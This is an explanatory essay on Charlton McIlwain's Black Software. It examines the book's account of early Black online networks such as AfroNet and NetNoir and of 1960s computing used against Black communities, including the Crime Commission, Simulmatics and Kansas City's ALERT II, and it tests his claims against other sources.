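# Charlton McIlwain's Black Software (2019): argument, history and reception

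## What does Black Software argue, and how is the book built?

*Black Software* is a history of computing in the United States by Charlton McIlwain, a professor of media, culture and communication at New York University. Oxford University Press published it in late 2019, with a copyright date of 2020 and the subtitle *The Internet and Racial Justice, from the AfroNet to Black Lives Matter*. McIlwain follows the Black hobbyists, engineers and entrepreneurs who built networks and online businesses from the 1970s to the 1990s. He also follows the government agencies, companies and universities that used computers against Black communities from the 1960s onward. AfroNet was a network of bulletin board systems that Black users in the United States and Canada ran for one another. People dialled into these computers by telephone to leave messages and swap files. Black Lives Matter is the movement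 against police violence and racism that grew out of a Twitter hashtag in 2013.

### From election campaigns to the history of computing

McIlwain earned his doctorate in communication at the University of Oklahoma and joined New York University in 2001. His early research was on how political candidates appeal to race to gain an edge over opponents, and *Race Appeal*, his book on the subject with Stephen Caliendo, won an award from the American Political Science Association in 2012. In the interview *Black Participation in the Development of Digital Spaces* (2023), McIlwain traced his interest in technology to *This Week in Race*, a blog that he and a colleague started in 2005 or 2006. The people he met through it did their own work online, and by about 2010 he was studying the medium itself to find out whether the structure of digital platforms produced racial inequality.

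One result was a study of web traffic, which he described in *The Black Engineers Who Opened Up The Computer Revolution* (2019), a Science Friday radio interview. People tended to move among sites with racial content or among sites without it, and seldom between the two, a pattern he likened to segregation. In 2015 or 2016 he founded the Center for Critical Race and Digital Studies, which began as a loose network of scholars asking similar questions.

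The book began as a search for the origins of Black Lives Matter. McIlwain had already worked with Deen Freelon and Meredith Clark on a report about the movement's use of digital media. In the introduction to *Black Software*, which YES! Magazine published as *Before #BlackLivesMatter*, he reasons that activists so skilled with digital tools must have had "a prior technical and political socialization". He expected to find its beginnings around 1994 or 1995, when the internet reached the general public, and he opened his interviews by asking people when they first went online. William Murrell, a former IBM engineer who had owned a computer shop in Cambridge, Massachusetts, said about 1978.

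That answer pushed the story back by some sixteen years. The way the story ended changed its character. In a November 2019 talk, recorded as Data & Society's *Black Software*, McIlwain recalled that the successes he was tracing had stopped by the late 1990s, and that the collapse struck him as somehow predictable. He went back to the 1960s to find out why. *Black Heroes of the Internet* (Howard, 2020) records that by 2018 McIlwain was lecturing at Oxford under the title "The Revolution Will Not Be Brought To You by IBM", and a chapter of the finished book has almost the same name. He had pitched something else to his publisher. He also told the Data & Society audience that he was a social scientist, used to confirming hypotheses, and not a historian.

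### What "black software" means

The phrase "Black Software" is older than the book. Kamal Al-Mansour, a lawyer who had worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, came into Murrell's shop with a collection of clip art, ready-made pictures for documents, that showed Black people at a time when most clip art showed white people. In *Making Space For Black Software*, an excerpt from the book, McIlwain quotes Murrell recalling the visit: "I called it Black Software." On the radio, McIlwain credited Al-Mansour with the phrase, and in his talk he said it was hard to tell which man came up with it. TeleRead, an e-book site whose reviewer has known Murrell since 1993, reports that nobody now remembers.

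In that first sense the phrase meant a kind of merchandise, but McIlwain defines it much more broadly. His definition covers the programs people want computers to run, who designs them and for what purposes, "what or who becomes its object or data", and how well the computer does the job. The definition doesn't mention race. Race enters through his cases, where he asks the same questions about programs that Black people made for themselves and programs that others made to "keep Black America docile and in its place".

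Al-Mansour's clip art, sold as CPTime, is an example of the helpful kind. Its designer was a Black man who had noticed that commercial software had no place for him, and his purpose was to fill that gap. Its objects were Black people, Africans and Muslims, in pictures chosen by someone from those communities. The name played on "colored people's time", an old joke about lateness, and Al-Mansour recalled that about a third of his audience disliked it. He told them it meant that the time had come for people of color to be online. As for performance, schools in Compton, California, bought CPTime for their classrooms, and McIlwain describes the resulting business as lucrative.

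On the harmful side, the book describes ALERT II, a computer system that the police of Kansas City, Missouri, introduced in 1968. Akpan's *Cleared History*, a magazine feature on the book, traces the system to a formula that IBM engineers helped devise for deciding how many officers to send to a call. A report of a "suspicious" Black person in a "low threat area" could bring four squad cars. McIlwain writes, in passages copied in Whiki's online notebook *McIlwain 2020*, that Black people neither designed such systems nor got jobs entering the data, but were themselves the data. The official purpose was more efficient police work, but McIlwain writes that the city wanted an answer to a "social, political, and criminal threat posed by black people", a line quoted in Apata's *Charlton McIlwain, ‘Black Software’*.

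How well ALERT II performed depends on which of those two purposes it is judged by, and McIlwain is less certain about purpose than his definition suggests. He concedes that police officials probably did not foresee what they were committing to when they put their faith in data. His definition starts from designers and their aims, so it does not easily fit a system that turns people into targets without anyone having planned it.

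McIlwain uses cocaine as an analogy to explain how one term can cover both systems. In the 1980s it was the drug of ambitious people in Silicon Valley, and he calls it a chemical technology that went with their drive to build and succeed. In South Central Los Angeles it became crack, whose effects are well known. He extends the comparison to antivirus programs, which find, isolate and remove malignant code, as he says "the crack code" did to Black people. He admitted in his talk that his wife still did not see why the cocaine was in the book. The analogy conveys that a technology can have opposite effects in different hands, but it is not evidence that clip art in Cambridge and police databases in Kansas City belong to a single history. McIlwain has to show that by other means.

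### Two stories, with the later one first

*Black Software* has a prologue and 17 chapters, according to the publisher's contents list, and McIlwain divides them into Book One and Book Two. In his talk he called Book Two "Collision Course", which is also the title of chapter eleven, so Book Two evidently begins there.

Book One runs from the mid-1970s to the dotcom bust at the turn of the century. Its heroes are the people McIlwain calls the Vanguard, including Murrell and Al-Mansour. Its chapters include "The Great Equalizer", "Black Software Comes to Cambridge", "The Battle for (Black) Cyberspace", "100 Years Black: A Cautionary Tale" and "Taking IT to the Streets". Book Two goes back to 1960, when students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and other Boston colleges briefly helped the Black students who had begun sit-ins against segregation in the South. It then covers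 IBM, government committees and the policing systems of the late 1960s. The last chapter is called "Digital Technology: Our Past Is Prologue".

The phrase "collision course" comes from a US Department of Labor news digest of August 2, 1965, in which Labor Secretary Willard Wirtz warned that civil rights and automation were heading for each other. President Lyndon Johnson signed the Voting Rights Act four days later. McIlwain discusses the two events together because he thinks historians had told the civil rights movement and the computer revolution as separate stories.

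Readers therefore meet the 1990s before the 1960s, in roughly the order in which McIlwain discovered them. The division is not strict, since Apata's page references place MIT's 1964 decision to limit its Black students to a single-digit number on page 21, early in Book One. But the order helps the argument because it encourages readers to see the 1960s as the explanation for the Vanguard's defeat. McIlwain also gave Akpan another explanation, that the Black entrepreneurs could not raise capital and were overtaken by people with more money. He would say that the shortage of capital and the police database have the same root, but they are different mechanisms, and proving one does not prove the other.

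### Sources and narration

McIlwain built the history largely from records that historians of the internet had not used for this purpose. *Excavating Future Histories of the Internet* (Emerson, 2021) lists among his sources newspapers from the *San Jose Mercury News* and the *Kansas City Times* to the student papers of Clemson University and MIT, along with corporate records, conference proceedings and government documents. McIlwain also worked in archives at Howard University and IBM and in a national collection on criminal justice, and conducted 15 interviews.

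McIlwain tells this history like a novelist, calling people by their first names, reporting their thoughts, and setting long stretches of remembered speech in italics. Al-Mansour, for example, carries his notebooks "like he was a prophet". McIlwain adopted this style late, after giving an earlier draft to his wife to edit. His ten-year-old son told him, "Mommy hated your book." McIlwain decided that he kept explaining, so he moved himself into the background and let the participants talk. Anita Say Chan, who hosted the Data & Society event, pointed out that he also imagines what historical figures might have said to one another. Reviewers have disagreed about how well this approach works.

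This approach makes the book less precise. In the excerpt on Al-Mansour, McIlwain dates the first sale under the CPTime name to December 15, 1989. He also writes that Al-Mansour left California in 1988, and that schools in Compton had bought CPTime before he left. These statements cannot all be right. The slip is small, but it shows how McIlwain combines trademark records with Al-Mansour's memories from thirty years later without showing which details come from which source.

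McIlwain also chose people to suit the story. BlackPlanet, a very large early Black online community, appears only in passing, for what he called "not a very good reason". By the time he reached it, the narrative was already getting out of hand and was mostly about men, so he gave the space to the journalist Farai Chideya. He also left out Indigenous pioneers of the web and much of what civil rights leaders had thought about technology. Because the Vanguard is a selection, readers cannot use the book to determine who mattered most.

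### Four claims to test

The publisher's summary, which appears on NYU Steinhardt's *Black Software* page, runs several propositions together. They need different kinds of evidence.

Black Software argues that Black people helped to shape the early internet. On Science Friday, McIlwain argued that the internet as people know it consists of users and what they make. His claim is therefore not about cables and protocols, and he agreed that his subjects were adding pieces to a network that already existed. He told Akpan that historians miss such contributions because they look for patents and machines. The claim requires that Black-run boards, directories and sites existed early and drew enough people to affect what others built, which dated documents and usage figures can test.

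Histories of computing then left these people out. McIlwain's favorite illustration, also reported in Marketplace's *How the history of Blackness on the internet was erased* (2021), is a thick encyclopedia of Black inventors, by Black authors, with an entry denying any significant Black contribution to the internet. He gives neither the encyclopedia's title nor the entry's exact words, so the story is hard to check, and a survey of the standard histories would be better evidence. He adds that his subjects were easy to find and that their stories were told briefly in the early 1990s, which means they were forgotten later. He partly blames the phrase "digital divide", the usual name for the gap between groups in access to computers and the internet. He says it hid the 5.2 million Black Americans who, by his figure, had a computer at home in 1995, against 40 million whites. In the 2023 interview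 he spoke of millions of Black people *online* in the early 1990s, which is a larger claim, since owning a computer did not mean having a connection.

The third proposition is that institutions built computing systems to control Black communities. According to the publisher's summary, those in power *used* computers against a perceived Black threat, but McIlwain writes in the introduction that computing was "built and developed" for that purpose. Police records and contracts could fairly easily show that computers were used this way. Showing that they were designed for it takes more evidence, and showing that Black unrest was the "first major problem" of the computer society, as he writes near the end of the book, takes more still. In 2023 he himself described officials who wanted to take tools that had already proved themselves in war and space exploration and apply them to the "race problem".

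Last, McIlwain argues that the early networks prepared the way for today's activism. He reports that he worked backward from Black Lives Matter organizers through one contact after another, and that many of these people knew, or knew of, each other. This is suggestive, but he would have found connected people anyway because he located them through their contacts. Stronger evidence would be organizers who learned their methods from the older networks, or practices that demonstrably passed from one to the other.

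### Can technology "outrun white supremacy"?

McIlwain asks in the introduction, and again at the end, whether present or future tools will ever "enable us to outrun White supremacy". He uses the term for a social order that keeps power with white people, not just for the beliefs of extremists. He thinks discussions of computer bias and fair algorithms avoid this question.

McIlwain never answers with a plain yes or no, but the introduction leans heavily toward no. He writes that white supremacy is the country's founding principle and also the "core programming" that came before computers and guided their first uses. If so, a better algorithm changes little, because it runs on top of the white supremacy it is supposed to escape. But he leaves room for resistance. In a passage on Anita Brown, who founded the group Black Geeks Online, he describes technological tools as able to "either support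 or resist white racial dominance". Book One is full of people who used them to resist, though he does not promise that such gains will last.

McIlwain's remarks since publication have varied. In October 2019 he told Science Friday that he was "still unsure", and in 2023 he called the question "largely rhetorical" and said technology had always been fundamentally a tool of oppression. Yet his remark that "we chose the wrong path", which Brown quotes in *3 ways to make technology more equitable*, implies that the outcome was not fixed in the programming. He was speaking of the 1960s, when some civil rights leaders proposed using computers against racial bias.

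## What did Black technologists build online, and did it lead to Black Lives Matter?

The members of McIlwain's Vanguard started out separately. William Murrell left IBM, moved in 1980 to Roxbury, a largely Black part of Boston, and ran MetroServe, a computer store and consultancy in Cambridge. Ken Granderson also settled in Roxbury after graduating from MIT, and his early internet business sold software and helped Black neighborhoods in the city get online. Kamal Al-Mansour came from Los Angeles. In *Oral History of Kamal Al Mansour* (McIlwain and Weber 2022), he called Murrell's store "a vital hub" because Black people in computing so rarely met one another. Marc Weber works at the Computer History Museum, and the interviews he and McIlwain recorded after the book came out add a good deal to it, including some material that fits poorly with McIlwain's argument.

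### Disks, a directory and a mailing list

Al-Mansour decided to write software after seeing a television program about *Culture*, an educational package by a Princeton professor that covered Michelangelo and the Greeks but nothing from Africa. He used HyperCard, a program that came free with the Macintosh, for building screens of text and pictures linked by buttons. His first title, *Africa Insight*, took up three floppy disks and held facts about African banks, universities and organizations. He went on to publish more titles under the company name AfroLink: *Who We Are*, on history; programs about the Caribbean and Islam; and *Pride and Purpose*, on self-esteem for younger schoolchildren. His first customer was Molefi Kete Asante, a leading scholar of Afrocentricity, who had read about the software in *Emerge* magazine. After CNN ran a two-minute report in about 1994, orders came in by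 phone for two weeks, some from as far away as Australia and West Africa.

He had also run a bulletin board, CPTime Online. It stayed much smaller because callers needed a modem and got only text, and he says his own disks "cannibalized" it. His success came mostly from disks sent through the mail, which makes him a pioneer of software more than of networks. The book describes early sales to schools in Compton, but when McIlwain asked him in 2022 about the market for the clip art before he left California, he answered that there were "not really" any customers yet. He had been drawing pictures for individual businesses, such as beauty shops and soul food restaurants.

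Derrick Brown, who grew up on a farm in Elloree, South Carolina, was studying for a master's degree in electrical engineering at Georgia Tech when the web reached the campus. The university had about 300 Black graduate students. Brown told McIlwain and Weber (2022), in *Oral History of Derrick Brown*, that he first got many of them to use email by announcing fish fries over it. He and some friends then put the scripts for connecting a home computer to the internet on a single floppy disk, which their student association distributed to raise money. He later became the association's president and said in his inaugural address that it was about to be "wired and crunk" ("crunk" is Southern slang for lively).

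The Universal Black Pages, a searchable directory of websites by and about people of African descent, grew out of the association's technology committee in 1994. Each listing included a short review by a human reader. Emerson calls Brown its co-creator, but he gives most of the credit to Alou Macalou, who wrote the software and came up with the name. Brown couldn't code, so he wrote the business plan, found the money and edited the listings. By his estimate, the directory grew from 300 sites in late 1994 to about 4,000 in early 1998, with another 3,000 waiting for a review. It drew perhaps 30,000 visitors in its best month, most of whom went to the page on Black fraternities and sororities.

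Those figures show that a student project found a real audience, but not that it changed how anyone else built online. Brown recalls first understanding his friends' idea as "a niched Yahoo", so in this case the mainstream web influenced the Black web.

Anita Brown, who was not related to Derrick Brown, had worked as a secretary for most of her life and wrote no code either. Her group, Black Geeks Online, was essentially an email newsletter and a large circle of acquaintances, who also met at card parties she held in Washington. She claimed as many as 25,000 members, a figure Derrick Brown says nobody ever checked. In a passage copied on Whiki, McIlwain values her above better-funded people because she saw that the revolution had to be "digitized and networked—not monetized".

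By then the members of the Vanguard knew one another, and many attended a gathering at the Congressional Black Caucus's annual conference in September 1996. Derrick Brown remembers the gathering as "a lot of posturing and not a lot of direction". Al-Mansour had gone to the same event two years earlier and found the politicians beautifully dressed and uninterested in what Black technologists could do for them.

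### How AfroNet carried a message

Most bulletin boards ran on a personal computer in somebody's home. A board with a single telephone line could take only one caller at a time. The machine's owner, called the system operator or sysop, decided who could use it and for what. Tom Jennings, a programmer who had used such boards since the 1970s, writes in *Fido and FidoNet* that a board is "a collection of social conventions encoded in software".

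In 1984 Jennings wrote a program that let boards telephone each other. The resulting network, FidoNet, linked more than 30,000 systems at its peak in the 1990s, according to Reed's *FidoNet*. Each board stored its outgoing messages and forwarded them in a bundle to another board late at night, when long-distance rates were low. Most areas had one board that accepted mail for all the others nearby, so a single long-distance call could carry everything bound for a city. A message could go privately to one reader or be sent as "echomail", which the network copied to every board that carried the same discussion.

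AfroNet was an echomail network of this kind. The best record of it is a directory of its boards as of July 29, 1994, which the University of Pennsylvania African Studies Center (1994) preserves. Art McGee, who kept lists of Black and African resources online, compiled it. He credits Ken Onwere with the idea for AfroNet and the sysops Idette Vaughan, Alex Hartley, Nathaniel Saunders and John Alston with making it work. He lists 36 boards, of which one was down and one had yet to open. Thirteen of the working boards had New York City telephone numbers, four were in and around Los Angeles, and one was in Ottawa. Several belonged to associations of Black firefighters or Black data processing workers, so AfroNet relied partly on ties that people already had offline. McGee's lists also had readers outside AfroNet. Patricia Kuntz, of the African studies program at the University of Wisconsin, referred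 librarians to him for up-to-date information on networks.

With McGee's addresses it is possible to follow a message from Vaughan's board in New York, The BlackNet, to a reader of Alex's Place, Hartley's board in Los Angeles:

1. A caller dials The BlackNet, joins an AfroNet discussion, types a message and hangs up. The message now exists only on Vaughan's computer, whose AfroNet address is 101:13/104. The first number stands for AfroNet, the second for a group of boards, most of them in the Northeast, and the third for this board.
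2. That night Vaughan's computer bundles the message with others and phones a board that serves as a hub. The hub makes copies for the other boards in the group.
3. One of the hubs places a long-distance call to group 10, which covers the Los Angeles boards, and hands over all the new messages at once.
4. Alex's Place, at 101:10/4, gets its copy on a local call. A reader there dials in the next day or the day after and sees the message. At the 2,400 bits per second that McGee gives for Hartley's modem, a page of text takes about eight seconds to appear.

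A reply went back the same way. McGee recorded addresses but not routes, so the two middle steps are inferred from usual FidoNet practice, and the actual hubs may have differed.

### When it began and who could join

McIlwain has given two dates for AfroNet. In the book, as Emerson reports, Onwere founded it in 1993 while living in San Diego. Speaking to Marketplace in 2021, McIlwain placed it in the late 1980s. The 1993 date is better supported, because it comes from the book, for which McIlwain interviewed Onwere, and because it fits McGee's list, which has a 1993 copyright and seems to describe something fairly new. In 2021 McIlwain may have been thinking of the Black-run boards that existed before anyone connected them.

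The disagreement over membership is harder to resolve. Emerson describes AfroNet as "free and open". Marketplace's introduction calls it invite-only, and in Reimagining the Internet's *The Prehistory of Black Twitter with Charlton McIlwain*, a 2021 podcast interview, McIlwain said it was "carefully curated" and "black only". McGee writes that African and African American sysops supported the network and that its purpose was to spread discussions on African and African American themes across the continent. He doesn't mention the race of callers, which a modem couldn't detect. He also published the boards' phone numbers and told anyone who was curious to write to a sysop, which is hard to reconcile with "invite-only", though any sysop could turn a caller away. AfroNet was probably Black-run and meant for Black users, but didn't require an invitation.

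Sysops had reason to guard AfroNet. On old bulletin boards and Usenet, a worldwide system of discussion groups, McIlwain found posts that Emerson describes as violently racist and misogynist. "Racism, fueled by anti-blackness, was already there when it began," he writes of the online world. Many white enthusiasts at the time celebrated the internet as a place where nobody's race would matter. Black users who met racist abuse elsewhere online did not have to explain or defend themselves on AfroNet. The members McIlwain interviewed said they had wanted to meet other Black people and gossip. He had expected them to describe the network in political terms, but they did not.

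### AOL and CompuServe look for an audience

In the mid-1990s America Online (AOL) and CompuServe were competing to sell monthly subscriptions to households, and both thought Black culture would attract customers. David Ellington, a Los Angeles lawyer, and Malcolm CasSelle, who had worked in digital publishing, formed NetNoir in January 1995. AOL picked the company from more than 1,700 applicants to a program for new content businesses and took a minority stake, McKissack reported that September in *Black Culture on the Net*. NetNoir opened to AOL's three million subscribers on June 19, the holiday that marks the end of slavery, with sections on music, sports, education and business. On July 5 it held a live chat with President Jean-Bertrand Aristide of Haiti, which McKissack describes as the first with a sitting head of state.

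Unlike AfroNet, NetNoir was meant for everyone. Ellington planned it as a "crossover" service, and when some Black members objected to white visitors, he told them they were misguided. In the book he says that "the business model of the next century is about inclusion". Lettie McGuire, the head programmer, called in to Science Friday in 2019 and recalled that a large part of the membership was white. She also thought NetNoir had at one point been the most visited website in the world, which is very unlikely.

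CompuServe planned a rival called GO AFRO and tried unsuccessfully to persuade AfroNet's members to rebuild there what they had made as volunteers. Even so, this is the clearest case in this history of a large company treating a Black-run network as its model, and it supports McIlwain's claim of influence better than any audience figure. Black Voices, which the journalist Barry Cooper started at a newspaper in Orlando, Florida, followed NetNoir onto AOL and did well.

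### How wide was the digital divide?

McKissack reported doubts that NetNoir could survive, because only 14 percent of Black households owned a computer. McIlwain has this kind of reasoning in mind when he objects to the phrase "digital divide".

McIlwain's figure for the number of Black Americans online in 1995 is too high. He told Marketplace that about 5.6 million African Americans owned a computer and a modem and were online that year. At the time, 14 percent of the roughly 12 million Black households had a computer. That is about 1.7 million homes and some five million people, which is close to his figure, but far fewer people were online. When the Census Bureau surveyed households for the Commerce Department in October 1997, about 8 percent of Black households and 21 percent of white ones had online access, while 19 percent of Black households and 41 percent of white ones had computers.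 Eight percent is about a million Black homes, so 5.6 million Black Americans could not have been online from home two years earlier.

So the gap was real, and it was wider for internet access than for computers. McIlwain's complaint still has some merit, because a million connected homes represented a substantial number of people, and averages don't describe AfroNet. But the government figures also help explain why investors hesitated to fund a business whose customers were mostly still offline.

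### Why most of the ventures were gone by 2000

McIlwain's explanation is that "the capital dried up". He told Marketplace that the early entrepreneurs had five to ten years before larger companies worked out how to make money from the web. Then advertising and firms like Google took over, and smaller businesses lost ground, with Black-owned ones losing it fastest. Their founders had degrees from Harvard, MIT and Stanford but knew nobody in venture capital. Some told him that investors rejected their ideas, which then appeared a year or two later in somebody else's company. He added on the podcast that investors came to prefer a single platform for everyone, on which Black users would be one community among many.

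The oral histories only partly support this. Al-Mansour had buyout offers, including one from Davidson and Associates, a large CD-ROM publisher. He didn't sell because he felt he owed it to his customers to keep serving them. Then the kind of information he sold for $60 to $80 became available free on the web. He admits that he "didn't pivot fast enough" and adds that CD-ROM publishing collapsed for everybody. More money would have given him time to adapt, but he would have faced the same collapse whatever his race.

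The Universal Black Pages broke up over a quarrel. Derrick Brown and his partners raised about $20,000, mostly from Georgia Tech graduates they had studied with, and Microsoft bought advertising to recruit minority staff. At the company's first formal meeting, in mid-1996, the founders fought over whose work counted, and a director resigned. The head of the university's business incubator, which had turned them down, had warned Brown that they might not make it. He said the money would come if a company's management, marketing and technology were sound. The partners separated in 1997, and Brown kept the site going alone for about another year. The story still gives some support to McIlwain's argument, because the tensions got worse as the money ran out, and Brown says he knew no venture capitalists until the incubator later hired him to build a database of them.

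NetNoir fits the explanation least. McIlwain himself said on Science Friday that its founders eventually sold it and made a lot of money.

The dot-com crash cannot explain what happened to AfroLink or the Universal Black Pages either, since technology shares only began to collapse in March 2000. The crash may have put weaker Black-owned companies that had lasted until then out of business, as it did many white-owned ones. To show that Black founders had a harder time than others, McIlwain would need to compare them with white founders of similar businesses in the same years. He relies on the Black founders' memories, which are consistent but give only one side.

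BlackPlanet is the strongest evidence against the idea that the market had no room left. Omar Wasow and Benjamin Sun launched it in September 1999, a few months before the crash, as a site where members built personal pages and met each other. By 2008 it had more than six million visitors a month, and the broadcaster Radio One paid $38 million for its parent company, which also ran sites for Asian American and Latino users. Black Voices also lasted, and later became part of the Huffington Post. BlackPlanet lost ground around 2011, when Facebook and Twitter were absorbing communities of every kind. McIlwain's account of general platforms absorbing separate ones fits that period well, but he uses it to explain a decline that happened a decade earlier.

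### From AfroNet to Black Twitter

On Reimagining the Internet, host Ethan Zuckerman asked McIlwain whether Black Twitter, the loose community of Black Twitter users, descended from the networks of the early 1990s. McIlwain said he saw "a straight line". He finds the same short, teasing messages in old AfroNet and Usenet conversations, along with the same readiness to put race up front and the same assumption that readers will get the joke. In his view, Twitter only added some features.

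These are good reasons to call AfroNet and Black Twitter alike, but they are weaker evidence that one produced the other, because people who share a culture offline are likely to talk in similar ways on any medium. Driscoll (2016), in *Social media's dial-up roots*, also traces many social media habits to the hobbyists who ran bulletin boards in general, so Black Twitter could have picked up those habits without AfroNet's influence.

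There was some continuity from one stage to the next. McIlwain says that many Black users heard about the web through the older boards, and CompuServe tried to hire AfroNet's members. After that, there is less evidence of continuity. Some board users refused to move to the web, most of the founders left the business, and McIlwain himself complains that everyone forgot them. He told Zuckerman that younger Black technologists had been delighted to read about their predecessors in his book, which suggests that they had not known about the Vanguard or learned their methods from it.

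AfroNet and Twitter also differed in how open they were to outsiders, which matters a great deal for politics. AfroNet's operators tried to avoid outside exposure, and the network was valuable because outsiders mostly stayed out. McIlwain acknowledges that Twitter's openness subjects Black users to harassment and makes them less frank. Yet he credits its "volume and visibility" with putting police violence back on the national agenda. A few dozen linked bulletin boards could not have supplied either, and the movement needed Twitter most for its exposure to outsiders.

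When McIlwain asked Black Lives Matter activists about their digital movement, they told him it was about organizing and training people to do the work, not about the internet. He kept replying that they could not have achieved it even five years earlier. He may well be right, but that argues for the importance of Twitter and smartphones in 2014 and does not explain what the networks of 1993 contributed.

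His research with Deen Freelon and Meredith Clark, which covered tweets from 2014 and 2015, supports each side in part. They found that few people used the Black Lives Matter hashtag in the year after its creation in July 2013. It came to stand for a movement only after crowds gathered in Ferguson, Missouri, where a police officer killed Michael Brown in August 2014. But they also found that activists' posts did much to spread news of Brown's death across the country. Zuckerman mentioned a newer paper by Travis Campbell of the University of Massachusetts, who found 15 to 20 percent fewer police killings in places with strong Black Lives Matter movements. McIlwain did not dispute the importance of local work. He said that when people ask him where the movement went after it faded from their screens, he points them to the courthouse and the city council.

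## How does the book say computing was turned against Black Americans?

The second half of *Black Software* goes back to the 1960s to explain why the Vanguard's success did not last. McIlwain argues that elite engineering schools kept Black students out while computing was developing. Officials who saw Black protest as a threat then used computers to contain it, and almost nobody from the communities they were watching was in a position to object.

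### Exclusion at MIT and IBM

In extracts copied on Whiki, McIlwain writes that MIT decided in the spring of 1964 that it could handle only a single-digit number of Black students. A few lines later he calls this a "de facto decision" that most elite science and engineering schools also made. The two descriptions differ, since admissions officers can admit very few Black students without anyone setting a limit. The physicist Shirley Ann Jackson, who entered MIT that autumn, was one of fewer than 20 Black students there, but such low enrollment doesn't prove that MIT had a quota.

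In the same academic year, the faculty wrote a good deal about Black people and the cities where they lived, and built machines that connected people and institutions. McIlwain also faults them because, he says, nobody asked whether computer networks would ease urban problems or make them worse.

The exclusion carried over into industry. IBM had developed the first widely used test for hiring programmers, the Programmer Aptitude Test, and McIlwain says it encouraged the belief that programming ability was innate. When the federal government began to demand equal opportunity, IBM advertised in Black communities, but for jobs that required science and engineering degrees. Few Black applicants had these degrees because the universities had admitted so few Black students.

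Some Black leaders saw the danger early. Roy Wilkins, who led the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People, knew that white Americans associated Black people with crime. He feared that someone would feed that association into a powerful computer, along with data that seemed to confirm it.

### Watts and the Crime Commission

In August 1965, a traffic stop in Los Angeles set off six days of violence in Watts, a largely Black district, and 34 people died. McIlwain returned to the subject in a 2022 essay, which Bunk excerpted as *The 1960s Experiment That Created Today's Biased Police Surveillance*. He writes that Watts "put a face to the problem" for the President's Commission on Law Enforcement and Administration of Justice, usually called the Crime Commission.

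President Johnson had created the commission on July 23, nineteen days before Watts, so the uprising may have influenced its work but did not prompt its creation. The commission's science and technology task force, which dates from April 1966, fits McIlwain's account better. But in *Science and technology and the president's crime commission past and future* (2018), Alfred Blumstein describes the task force as "somewhat of an afterthought", added because scientists and the criminal justice system had so little to do with each other. Blumstein knew the task force firsthand, since the commission's staff list names him as director of science and technology. McIlwain's essay gives that role to Saul Gass, a mathematician at IBM, which makes the company look more central to the commission than it was.

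The commission published its findings in February 1967 as *The Challenge of Crime in a Free Society*. The task force examined 1,905 crimes in Los Angeles to find out what helped police make arrests. Police took an average of 4.1 minutes to respond to emergency calls that ended in an arrest, and 6.3 minutes when the crime went unsolved. The researchers warned that this was only a correlation. They modeled an imaginary city of about half a million people and compared ways to respond faster. A computer in the command center saved 119 seconds of delay for each dollar spent, while an extra patrol car saved 21. The commission recommended that large police departments try computer-aided dispatching.

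The commission also proposed linked databases of wanted people, stolen property and arrest records. The FBI was already setting up a national file of wanted people and stolen property. But the commissioners warned of "a massive central dossier", wanted old arrests purged, and noted that FBI records lacked the court's decision in 35 percent of cases. Someone a court had cleared could therefore still look like a criminal.

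McIlwain writes that Black people "were not at the table" when officials discussed what to do with these systems, although two of the 19 commissioners were Black. They were Whitney Young, the head of the National Urban League, and James Parsons, a federal judge. Neither was an engineer, so McIlwain's point about who designed the systems still holds.

### Simulmatics and the riots of 1967

The Simulmatics Corporation sold computer predictions of how people would behave. In *Of course technology perpetuates racism. It was designed that way* (2020), an essay for MIT Technology Review, McIlwain says that Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist at MIT, started the company to help John F. Kennedy win the Black vote in 1960, and succeeded.

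Jill Lepore tells the story differently in *If Then* (2020), her history of Simulmatics. Edward Greenfield, an advertising man, founded the company, and Pool led its research. Pool's team sorted interviews from old opinion polls into 480 types of voter and estimated how each type would respond to an issue. In its first report, on Black voters in the North, the company advised the Democrats to take a stronger stand on civil rights. That report is hard to count as a use of computing against Black Americans. Lepore also doubts that the company got Kennedy elected and treats most of its later work as a failure, whereas McIlwain calls it "wildly successful" in *Black Software*.

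McIlwain objects most to the work Simulmatics did in 1967. After uprisings that summer in Newark, Detroit and many other cities, President Johnson appointed the National Advisory Commission on Civil Disorders, known as the Kerner Commission. The commission hired Simulmatics to study how the news media had covered the events. According to McIlwain, the company sent teams of three into the affected neighborhoods to interview influential Black residents, and then others in places such as barbershops and churches. The teams asked about the news, but also recorded how people had moved around and whom they had talked to. They also collected figures on tolls, gasoline sales and bus routes.

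McIlwain believes that the media study was a pretext. He writes that Johnson and other leaders wanted to trace how information traveled during protests so that they could find the movement's leaders and "decapitate" it. The list of data makes his suspicion understandable, but he offers no instruction or contract to support it, and he concedes that officials "didn't accomplish this directly". The Kerner Commission's report, however, used the study in its chapter on the news media, which concluded that reporters had exaggerated some of the violence and failed to explain its causes.

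The commission's best-known finding, that white society is "deeply implicated in the ghetto", came in 1968 from the commissioners themselves and not from Simulmatics. McIlwain admires the report and says the nation ignored the way forward it showed. What lasted, in his view, was the belief that computers could model people and therefore manipulate them.

He goes further in the 2020 essay, saying that this kind of information helped create the police databases of the late 1960s. The dates don't support that, because the Crime Commission had published its plans for such databases in February 1967, months before the uprisings that Simulmatics studied.

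### IBM and ALERT II

IBM went into policing partly to find customers. In *More than a Glitch*, a book on bias in technology, Meredith Broussard (2023) quotes McIlwain's portrait of Thomas Watson Jr., the head of IBM. Watson had committed himself to Johnson's War on Poverty and wanted to help the urban poor, but "he didn't know what he was doing". The portrait is damaging, but it doesn't present Watson as setting out to control Black people. Broussard sees his effort as the start of a lasting pattern, in which technology companies offer to solve social problems they don't understand.

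McIlwain's main example of what followed is Kansas City, Missouri. David Kalat, a consultant, describes the setting in *Nervous System*, an article on police computing. On April 9, 1968, the day of Martin Luther King's funeral, Black students marched to City Hall because their schools had stayed open. Police fired tear gas, and in the rioting that followed they killed five Black men and a teenager, all unarmed. On July 1, the department launched a computer system called ALERT (Automated Law Enforcement Response Team), which Kalat presents as part of the city's response. Planning had probably begun before the riot, since twelve weeks is very little time to build such a system.

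By 1973 the police were using a version called ALERT II. The department designed and ran the system itself, and courts, prosecutors and jails also used it through terminals as far as 200 miles away. Staff entered arrests, warrants, traffic tickets, court dates and probation records. For each person they could record race, sex, date of birth, height, weight, hair and eye color, aliases and addresses.

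An officer who had stopped someone radioed a name or license plate to a dispatcher, who typed it in and was supposed to have an answer within ten seconds. The screen showed any warrants and past crimes, and a warning if the person might be dangerous. Name searches matched by sound, so different spellings brought up the same people. An address search could list everyone on file who lived there or within half a block on the same street.

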